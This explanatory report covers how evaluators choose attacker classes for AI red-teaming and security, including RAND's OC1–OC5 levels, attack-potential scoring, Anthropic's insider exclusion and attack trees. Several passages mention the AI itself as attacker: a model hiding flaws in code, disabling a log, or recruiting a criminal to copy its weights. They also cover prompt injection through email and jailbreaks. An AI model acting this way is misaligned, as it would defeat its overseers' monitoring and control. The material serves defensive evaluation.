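# How Assumptions About Attacker Capability Shape AI Control and Red-Team Evaluations

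## Attacker classes and how they enter an AI evaluation

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI systems by attacking them. Before each test, someone must choose which attacker to imitate: an amateur with an ordinary account, a criminal group, a state intelligence service, an employee with a grudge, or the AI system itself. This choice determines how much time, money and access the testers get, and it limits what anyone can conclude if the system withstands the attack.

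A threat model specifies what the defender protects, from whom, and what that attacker can do. For example, a short threat model could be "Keep customer records from outsiders who can email the company's AI assistant but cannot log in." *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of security work on AI systems that act through tools, also includes in the threat model what the system assumes it can trust, and sorts attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the hidden instructions a developer gives the model, and white-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

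An attacker class is a group of possible attackers whom the evaluator treats as alike in skill, money, time, access and tools, for instance "people with no laboratory training and a few thousand dollars". A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses; contractors whom a developer pays to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules are one. What they usually try to get past is a safeguard, a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model, such as a filter on its answers. (The word also has a wider use: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply it to any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm.)

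Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other available resources. If 10 in 100 students finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 25 in 100 finish it with both a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A control evaluation tests whether safety measures would hold if the AI itself were trying to defeat them. For example, researchers might instruct a model to hide a flaw in a program and count how often the reviewers catch it.

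According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, all other design choices in red-teaming depend on the threat model, which defines which attacks are allowed and which outputs count as harm. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files, since lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. If the bank fears persuasion but equips the team for burglary, the vault stays locked and the bank gets a false sense of security.

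A team's testing software can determine which attackers an evaluation covers without anyone noticing. CSET examined 23 tools for AI red-teaming and related testing and found that their technical features amount to built-in threat models. NVIDIA's Garak runs a ready-made set of tests that centres on prompt injection, the use of oddly formatted text to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets the team define the attacker, but the team must supply its own test data and code. Testers who cannot program are largely limited to the attacker the toolmaker had in mind.

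### Three kinds of attacker

The attacker in an AI evaluation can be a person who misuses the model, a person who steals it or tampers with it, or the model itself. Much of this division follows *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The paper puts mistakes, which have no adversary, in a separate category. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering deals with mistakes, and a red team that imitates an attacker may never find them.

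A misuser queries the model through an account and faces refusals, filters and bans. A thief tries to steal the weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the protections the company plans for its most capable models, explains that anyone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove every safeguard that came with the model. The model itself can also be the attacker. Shah and colleagues propose treating it as an untrusted insider, meaning an attacker who already has legitimate access, and restricting and monitoring it accordingly.

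Real cases may not fit neatly into one of these classes. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights. An outsider might also plant instructions in an email so that someone else's assistant reads them and sends out company data. That attacker is neither an ordinary user nor someone stealing the model.

Google's framework covers all three attackers and shows how an assumption about them can lead to a security decision. For a model that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends security designed against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and no higher. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of OC3, the middle of five levels of attacking operation defined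 by RAND, a US research organisation. This reasoning works if the thief and the eventual user are the same person. However, a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and Google says that a leak could be highly damaging.

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it accepts that risk and recommends the same security level anyway. It reasons that automated defence could reduce the harm and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It regards misuse by its own insiders as covered by baseline controls such as background checks. For a model that might copy itself to outside systems, Google uses RAND's security levels, while acknowledging that RAND did not design them for that case.

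### From assumption to verdict

Evaluators name an attacker, grant it access and a budget, run the attack, compare the result with a threshold, and then state a safety claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes a hypothetical developer through all five steps. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help people do large-scale harm.

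They name a novice attacker who has little or no experience in the relevant field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute similarly suggests that a requirement that safeguards must prevent malicious cyberattacks is more valuable when it lists the threat actors and the assumptions behind it.

Next, the developer equips a red team to do at least as much as that novice could. The testers may use the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They are contractors with credentials in evading safeguards. They earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the developer, since shares would give them a reason to fail. Shah and colleagues worry that a real attacker may try much harder than any test team. To compensate, they would tell the testers everything about the defences, or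 loosen the defences for the test.

The team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. This gives a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion.

Time on its own is not a risk, however, and the threshold is a level of risk. Clymer and colleagues bridge the gap with a formula for expected yearly damage:

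R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts by novices in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of the time t that novices will invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The risk the assistant adds is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce this added risk by slowing novices down. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes another E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold T.

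Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems right. Many of those parameters describe the novice, including the number of attempts, the novice's patience and the chance of success. These change with the attacker class, even if the assistant and its safeguards stay the same.

The claim at the end is that the assistant does not increase risk above T, which sounds like a claim about everybody. In the written-out argument, the red-team result supports only the part about novices. The other attackers drop out through separate premises:

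- Experts judge, from tests of the model's capabilities, that it can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route.
- No outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.
- Models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing.

Each of these may be true, but the red team tested none of them. Even the developer's promise to correct a dangerous deployment within a month depends on attackers being slow. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month is too long if a general method of evading the safeguards would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

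A developer can also use a scope exclusion, an explicit statement that a test or standard does not cover a given attacker class. The AI Security Institute, for example, states in one sentence that its document does not cover security against model theft.

### One defence, four attackers

Suppose a company sells access to an AI assistant and filters its questions and answers. A red team finds that extracting each forbidden answer takes about six hours of trickery. A novice would need 50 such answers to complete a certain harmful project, or about 300 hours of work. The company has good evidence that hardly any novice persists beyond 200 hours, so the filter passes the evaluation.

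A trained specialist already knows most of the steps and needs only three answers that are not available elsewhere. Getting them past the filter takes 18 hours, so the filter fails. A thief who copies the weights spends no time bypassing the filter, because it runs only on the company's servers. Finally, suppose the company also lets the model write code for its internal systems, and the model is the attacker. The filter would not catch the model disabling a log, because it only scans customer conversations for forbidden topics.

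The filter is the same in every case, and the red team's figure of six hours is correct in each. The company could truthfully announce that "the safeguards passed red-teaming," but a customer could easily assume this also covers the specialist and the thief.

### Where red-teaming came from, and what AI red teams left behind

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that RAND ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using teams that imitated attackers on classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired specialist "tiger teams" for similar work.

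In the war games, the red team always played a specific adversary. AI red-teaming has often been vaguer about who the attacker is. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* (2023) reports that some experts consider trying out prompts on a chatbot closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams often skip structured threat modelling. A computer security red team writes down a specific attacker's goals, resources and habits, then imitates that attacker. According to the paper, AI red teams tend to leave the attacker implicit, look only at the model, and overlook easier routes to the same end. For example, research on extracting forbidden text from a chatbot may never check whether a web search would turn up the same text.

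The evidence comes from an earlier literature review that covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team and its client normally agree on the scope and the attacker. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but an unstated attacker is still a problem for anyone who has only the published result.

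Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the AI or the software around it. They are responding to the view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They accept speculative threat models if these are comprehensive and grounded in reality. How realistic an imagined attacker must be is a separate dispute, and neither side needs to object to describing the attacker in writing.

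Some newer papers state what access the attacker has. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a program that learns to attack AI agents, specifies an attacker who can change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files and has a limited number of queries. The program sometimes also sees the target's full run afterwards. Many outsiders would lack this advantage, but the paper mentions it, so readers can allow for it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that testers routinely record which prompts, documents, web pages, logs or training data the attacker can influence, as carefully as they now record network access and privileges.

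An evaluation may specify an attacker that no available red team can imitate. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), commercial red teams can imitate persistent non-state groups and some leading cyber-capable institutions, but the top class, OC5, far exceeds their abilities, and no general standard exists for testing against it. CSET also noted after a workshop on AI testing that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

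Passing an evaluation is sometimes good evidence that a system would also resist attackers who were not modelled. A system that held against a well-funded team of specialists will probably hold against an amateur with the same access and the same aim. But this inference requires attackers who differ only in strength, and the bank's burglar and smooth talker can't be ranked that way because they rely on different skills.

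## Scales that rank attackers by capability

A developer deciding how much security to buy needs some way to rank attackers, even if those with different skills, such as a burglar and a smooth talker, can't be ranked against each other. Google uses levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how AI companies could prevent the theft of a model's weights. The report sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

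| Level | Title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (an insider has access instead) |
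| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

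RAND classifies operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker's untargeted attack counts as OC1, and a capable hacker group's attack on a low-priority target counts as OC2. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. To choose a level, a developer therefore has to consider who the attacker is and guess how much that attacker wants the weights.

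Each definition is a rough upper limit, so a team of three with $100,000 exceeds OC2 and belongs in OC3, along with teams that have ten times the money. The budgets also rise unevenly, increasing a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but tenfold at the other two steps.

A budget can also be a poor measure of a state's capability. In RAND's example, someone estimates that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that has already developed one can reuse it, so its next operation costs far less. The definitions account for this by listing infrastructure as well as money.

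### From 38 attack vectors to five security levels

To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting software the company forgot to update. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors in the real world.

The research team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how feasible the attack vectors were for attackers at each level, commented on the tentative scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are a rough average of the experts' opinions, though RAND disregarded any opinion contradicted by documented attacks.

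The scores run from 1 to 5, and each gives the chance that a single operation at that level succeeds. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic protections. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps.

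A protection against a given vector then goes into the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on it. These five vectors each enter at a different level:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Protection starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
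| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The rule adds 10 of the 38 vectors at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1 at SL5. (RAND's text counts eight vectors that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table contains nine.) The only vector added at SL5 is the military takeover, so the scores explain very little of the difference between SL4 and SL5. Most of that difference comes from expert judgement about how thoroughly to defend against the same attacks. Under RAND's (2024) benchmarks, for example, a company needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

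The experts disagreed most about these top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Evidence is also scarcest at these levels, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for the strongest attackers therefore deserve less trust than those for amateurs and criminals.

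The rule also treats a score of 1 as "infeasible", which can be misleading when there are many attackers. Suppose ten amateurs each have an independent 15% chance of succeeding with an attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, but the rule would still leave protection against that attack out of SL1. RAND points out that many attempts raise the overall chance of success, but the rule uses only the score for a single operation. A company that expects many weak attackers would have to correct for this itself.

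The scores also measure more than capability. Each combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to, given the costs and risks. This may be why a military takeover scores only 2 even for the world's most powerful states, which could presumably overrun an office building but would rarely choose to.

RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks could change very quickly. It flags seven vectors, including social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific vectors. Developers should recheck the 2024 scores for those seven before relying on them.

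### The same levels with a different target

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a new training method. It studies how companies could protect this knowledge. It keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including former employees and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation.

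Model weights are very large files, so a thief has to move a lot of data unnoticed, but a researcher can give away a valuable training trick in a few sentences of casual conversation. RAND's summary page for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that seeing a screen may be enough to obtain some insights.

The change of target greatly affected the ratings for the weakest attackers. In the 2024 table, bribery and extortion both score 1 at OC1 and OC2 and rise to 4 at OC3. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats, which work through people rather than computers, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. They gave similar ratings to exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. According to the later report, such attacks succeed mainly because the defender's staff make mistakes. The attacker therefore needs little skill, and an amateur with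 the same $1,000 budget as in the 2024 report may only need to listen.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the ratings. For the 2026 report, 20 experts judged each vector on a binary scale, and the researchers combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score could therefore mean only that most experts thought an attack was feasible, whereas a 5 in 2024 meant that the attack would succeed more than 80% of the time. Direct comparisons between the 2024 and 2026 scores are therefore unreliable, though the general finding about people is plausible without them.

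The 2026 report also ties protections less closely to attackers' capabilities. Under the 2024 rule, a protection belongs at the lowest level whose attackers can carry out the attack it guards against. Protections against attacks that amateurs can carry out would therefore belong at the first level. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place exit procedures for staff and security training about leaks at the second level, and software that monitors employees' behaviour at the third. They explain that they balanced protection against cost. This is reasonable, but it means that a company at the first level shouldn't assume it is safe from everything an amateur can do.

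### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

Evaluators who follow Common Criteria (2022), an international methodology for testing the security of IT products such as smart cards, calculate the "attack potential" an attack requires. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors used in the calculation: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The developer states the attack potential it assumes attackers have, and the evaluators check whether the product withstands attackers at that level.

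Evaluators give an attack points for each factor and add them up. The total corresponds to a named grade, such as "Enhanced-Basic". GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, gives the lowest and highest scores for four of the factors. An attack gets 1 point if it takes less than a week and 19 if it takes more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in different fields. Knowledge runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets, and opportunity from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

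Suppose evaluators testing a device that stores encryption keys find two attacks. In the first, an untrained person uses closely guarded design documents. In the second, a team of experts works from public information. Both attacks take less than a week, with unlimited access to the device and the same ordinary equipment.

| Factor | Layman with secret documents | Team of experts with public information |
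|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total before equipment | 12 | 9 |

Equipment adds the same number of points to both totals, so the first attack is rated harder. That rating makes sense for an outsider, who would have to obtain the documents. But an employee who already has them could carry out the first attack with a few days' work, while the second would require recruiting a team. The points measure what an attack requires and don't account for what a particular attacker already has.

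This system has an advantage over RAND's levels because anyone can see how it weighs one resource against another. Secret documents add 11 points and a team of experts adds 8. Anyone who finds these values unrealistic can change them and recalculate the total. The list of factors can also be revised. For example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a European Union version for hardware, has a separate factor for the attacker's access to sample devices.

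Smart card evaluators also separate two stages that RAND's scores combine. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), they score the discovery of an attack and its later use separately, then add the two scores. The distinction matters once someone publishes a script for the attack. Suppose a team of experts needs more than four months to find an attack that a layman can then repeat in under a day. On the smart card scale that GlobalPlatform reproduces, discovery gets 6 points for time and 7 for expertise, and use gets 3 for time and none for expertise. The total is 16, but only the 3 points for use apply to someone who downloads the script. Something similar happens when a user posts a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards, and others copy it.

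A rating can also become outdated. Common Criteria evaluators who test a product built from certified parts can normally set aside weaknesses that were public when the parts were certified, but must reconsider them if it becomes apparent that new technology has made one much easier to exploit. They also check whether a harmless weakness in one part becomes exploitable when combined with a weakness in another. Combinations are a problem for both kinds of scale. GlobalPlatform notes that multi-part attacks get little consideration, and RAND acknowledges that scoring attack vectors one at a time misses an attacker's ability to combine them creatively.

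### What a single scale loses

An attacker's capability consists of several quantities, such as skill, people, time, money, infrastructure, access and perhaps others. One attacker outranks another only if it has at least as much of every quantity and more of at least one. For example, a hacker with two months and $20,000 outranks a hacker who has the same skill and access but only two weeks and $5,000. If one attacker has more money and the other has more access, neither outranks the other.

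A scale replaces the list with one number, s(a), for each attacker a. On any sensible scale, s(a) ≥ s(b) whenever a outranks b. The reverse does not follow, because two attackers can have equal or different scores when neither outranks the other. A system that withstands an attacker with a score of 4 may therefore fall to one with a score of 3, if the first attacker does not outrank the second.

OC3 contains two attackers who cannot be put in order:

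| | Ten-person crime group | Disgruntled senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| People and skill | Ten experienced security professionals | One person, with much less security expertise |
| Money | Up to $1 million | Much less |
| Infrastructure | Major, already built | Little or none |
| Access to the company | None | Significant |

The crime group is ahead on the first three rows and the researcher on the last. Suppose a developer updates its software every day and trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, but lets 300 researchers copy the weights freely. The crime group may spend its million dollars and still fail to get the weights, while the researcher can simply copy them. Suppose another developer requires two colleagues to approve every copy but forgets to update an old server that can reach the weights. There, the researcher fails and the group gets in through the server. A test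 against one of these attackers would not have predicted the result for the other at either company.

RAND is aware of the mismatch between outside hackers and insiders, but it groups them in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore partly reflects the defender's costs. To compensate, SL3 includes the measures against both attackers, and its red-teaming requirements include tests of insider threats. The grouping does no harm to a company that implements all of SL3, but it can mislead when a company hires outside hackers, gives them no inside access, and then reports that it has tested its security "against OC3".

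The OC3 scores have the same ambiguity. For each attack vector, RAND scored whichever OC3 attacker would be best at it, so the column describes a composite of hackers, employees and terrorists. Scoring this way is cautious and useful for choosing protections, but a red team could not imitate the composite by copying any one real attacker.

The levels above OC3 don't solve the problem either. Each of RAND's categories includes, by definition, the capacities of all the lower ones, so OC4 should include whatever the disgruntled researcher can do. But the researcher is already inside, while an intelligence agency has to acquire an insider first. RAND gives an OC4 operation a 60–80% chance of success with bribery and a 40–60% chance of getting an agent hired. A company working toward the higher security levels also gets no protection from insiders at SL2, which leaves them out even though RAND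 describes them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Willingness to take risks may not rise with rank either. An intelligence agency could abandon an operation that might expose its other work, whereas an angry employee might accept losing a job or even going to prison. A weaker attacker who doesn't mind getting caught can try attacks that a stronger one would avoid.

There is still a good case for a simple scale, because developers and governments want to require more security as models become more dangerous, and they need defined levels to which they can tie those requirements. RAND argues that without shared reference points, organisations can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires. Most of the quantities also tend to increase together. A state that can pay 1,000 specialists for several years will usually have good infrastructure too, so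 a single number loses fairly little information about outside attackers.

Access is the main exception, because a person can get it by taking a job. Money spent on defences against outsiders does not remove this risk. RAND stresses that protection against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another, and its list of organisations breached despite heavy investment in security includes Microsoft, from which the hacker group Lapsus$ stole source code. An evaluator could keep most of the scale's convenience by reporting both the outside attacker's level and the access the attacker has at the start. "OC3 without inside access" is much harder to misread than "OC3".

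### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy draws the line between the attackers it covers and those it excludes through the middle of a level of attacker capability. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company has said it will add protections, for example in helping people make chemical or biological weapons. One set of protections, the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, concerns the theft of model weights. According to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026), version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote so that the standard excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

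Version 2.2 still covered a broad set of attackers. Anthropic committed to protecting the weights against most attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The commitment excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

The footnote divided insiders by access. A "basic" insider has no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. A "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. The word "sophisticated" is a little misleading, because a researcher who knows nothing about hacking could qualify. In effect, the standard covered basic insiders and excluded sophisticated ones. Of the attackers RAND places in OC3, it covered the ten-person crime group but excluded the disgruntled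 researcher.

A company may still protect against attackers that its security standard excludes. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 protections, which included requiring colleagues to approve any temporary access to the weights and using red teams to simulate insider attacks. Such measures would make theft harder for excluded insiders too. But after version 2.2, a successful theft by one of these insiders would not have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard.

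Critics pointed out that the exclusion may also weaken the promise about outsiders. Hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, and RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders or take over their devices. If a crime group steals the login of a researcher who can reach the weights, it has the powers of an excluded insider, but the standard still covers it. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have to stop the group before it gets the login or have controls that would also stop the researcher.

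In another dispute later in 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was breaching its own policy by running its models, and therefore storing their weights, in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy covered corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at those three companies. Such a team could get physical access to the machines with a senior executive's backing and, if competent, could probably then extract the weights. The critic considered such a theft unlikely but thought that the policy, as written, promised protection against it.

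Anthropic staff replied that the May 2025 change put the scenario out of scope. They counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, regardless of employer, and noted that a US government definition of insider threats seemed to support this reading. They also grouped these people together because security against them is hard for similar reasons wherever they work, and because companies already have an interest in keeping their number small. They added that, at the models' current level of ability, the main worry was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that theft by a large cloud company would add little to that risk. The company also said that ASL-3 protections applied to the cloud systems without exception.

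The critic answered that other readers had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of them with the relevant access. If the term included everyone at the cloud companies who could access the machines, the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Anthropic staff thought this estimate was far too high. They meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic, and they could not explain why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

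This clarification partly helped the critic by narrowing the exclusion. A data-centre manager who can walk up to a machine but has no authority to use the weights would no longer count as an excluded insider. If that manager helped an espionage team, the standard would apply, and Anthropic would have to be able to stop the attack. The argument then turned to whether it could. Defenders of cloud security pointed to Amazon hardware that prevents Amazon's own staff from accessing customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in it. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections.

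The critic seems right that the wording was unclear, since Anthropic's own staff read it more narrowly than the text suggests. It is harder to judge whether the company broke its policy, because that depends on technical arrangements it has not made public. The dispute also complicates the advice to state an attacker's access separately, because access can mean being able to stand next to a machine, being able to log in to it, or having permission to use what is on it. A cloud technician may have only the first.

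Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. By 26 May, Anthropic had made three smaller revisions that, among other changes, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, provided for outside review of the Risk Reports, and revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company's summaries of these four versions don't mention insiders or cloud providers' staff, so they do not show whether the 2025 exclusion still applies.

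## How attack trees turn an attacker class into a list of tests

Once a developer has chosen an attacker class, such as outsiders with up to $2,500, its red team still needs to know which attacks to try. It can list them using an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative and jointly required steps. The idea grew out of fault trees, which engineers draw to work out how a system could fail, and Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) popularized it.

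In Schneier's first example, the root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening a safe. Below the root are four ways to do this: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. The attacker needs only one of them, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. This is an AND node because the attacker has to get the owner to say the combination and be listening when they do. Steps that the analyst doesn't break down further are leaves.

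A thorough attack tree includes many attacks that a particular attacker would never try. Schneier notes that organised criminals may pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students studying a system usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. A year earlier, *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) had proposed describing adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and considering countermeasures only for attacks that fit those adversaries. Filtering the attacks in a tree the same way can produce a list of tests.

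### How to combine the values

The analyst gives each leaf a value, such as its cost or whether it requires special equipment. Simple rules then give the value of every node above, up to the root:

| Value | OR node | AND node | Meaning at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any child is | Possible only if every child is | Whether any attack can work |
| Cost | Minimum | Sum | Cost of the cheapest attack |
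| Skill required | Minimum | Maximum | Lowest skill that is enough for some attack |
| Chance of success | Maximum | Product, if the steps are independent | Chance of success on the best path |

The cost rules describe an attacker who picks the cheapest alternative and pays for every necessary step. The skill rules require an attacker good enough to complete the hardest step of the attack. The rules for the chance of success describe an attacker who commits to a single path.

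Schneier did not formally define what a tree means, and researchers criticised the ambiguity, according to Mantel and Probst (2019). *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2006) supplied a definition in which a tree represents an "attack suite", a set of attacks that each consist of the leaves an attacker must carry out together. At an OR node, the analyst pools the attacks from all the children. At an AND node, the analyst joins one attack from each child, in every possible combination. The paper's sample tree, about getting a free lunch in a restaurant, unfolds into six attacks. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they unfold into the same suite.

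This definition lets us check whether a rule is sound, since equivalent trees should give the same answer. Mauw and Oostdijk show that they do if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule and the order and grouping of the children make no difference. Cost meets these conditions when AND adds and OR takes the minimum, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). The chance of success also meets them when AND multiplies and OR takes the maximum, because x · max(y, z) = max(xy, xz).

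An analyst can compute the attacker's cheapest option by working up an attack tree from its leaves, but not the defender's. Suppose every attack requires step X plus either Y or Z, and blocking these steps costs $3 for X and $2 each for Y and Z. The natural rules for the defender take the minimum at an AND node, since blocking one necessary step is enough, and the sum at an OR node, since the defender must block every alternative. For this tree, they give min(3, 2 + 2) = $3. If the analyst first lists the two attacks, X with Y and X with Z, the same rules give 2 + 2 = $4, because they add the cost of stopping each attack separately even though blocking X once stops both.

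### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to read a confidential file on a company's server, and the company's analyst can think of three ways to do it:

- **(a)** Log in as an employee, which requires buying a password for $1,000 and passing a second login check for $2,000.
- **(b)** Bribe an employee for $20,000.
- **(c)** Find a new software flaw for $100,000.

The root is an OR node with three children, and (a) is an AND node. Branch (a) costs $1,000 + $2,000 = $3,000, so the root costs min($3,000, $20,000, $100,000) = $3,000.

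The company decides to test against outsiders with up to $2,500. All three branches cost more than that, so the analyst removes them and nothing is left to test. The analyst has to compare the budget with the cost of the whole attack, because each of the two steps in (a) costs less than $2,500 and an analyst who checked only the leaves would have kept both.

Now suppose the price of passing the second check halves to $1,000. Branch (a) then costs $2,000 and returns to the list. The red team has one test to run: starting with nothing, can a tester get a password and pass the second check for $2,500 or less? The branch belongs on the list whenever the second check costs $1,500 or less, because the whole attack then costs at most $2,500. The empty list would therefore be wrong if the true price were at least 25% below the analyst's $2,000 estimate.

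Next, consider an insider who also has $2,500 but already has a password that works for this server. The first leaf now costs nothing:

| Branch | Outsider | Outsider, cheaper check | Insider | Insider, cheaper check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Password and second check | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| (b) Bribe | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| (c) New software flaw | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
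| Left to test at $2,500 | Nothing | (a) | (a) | (a) |

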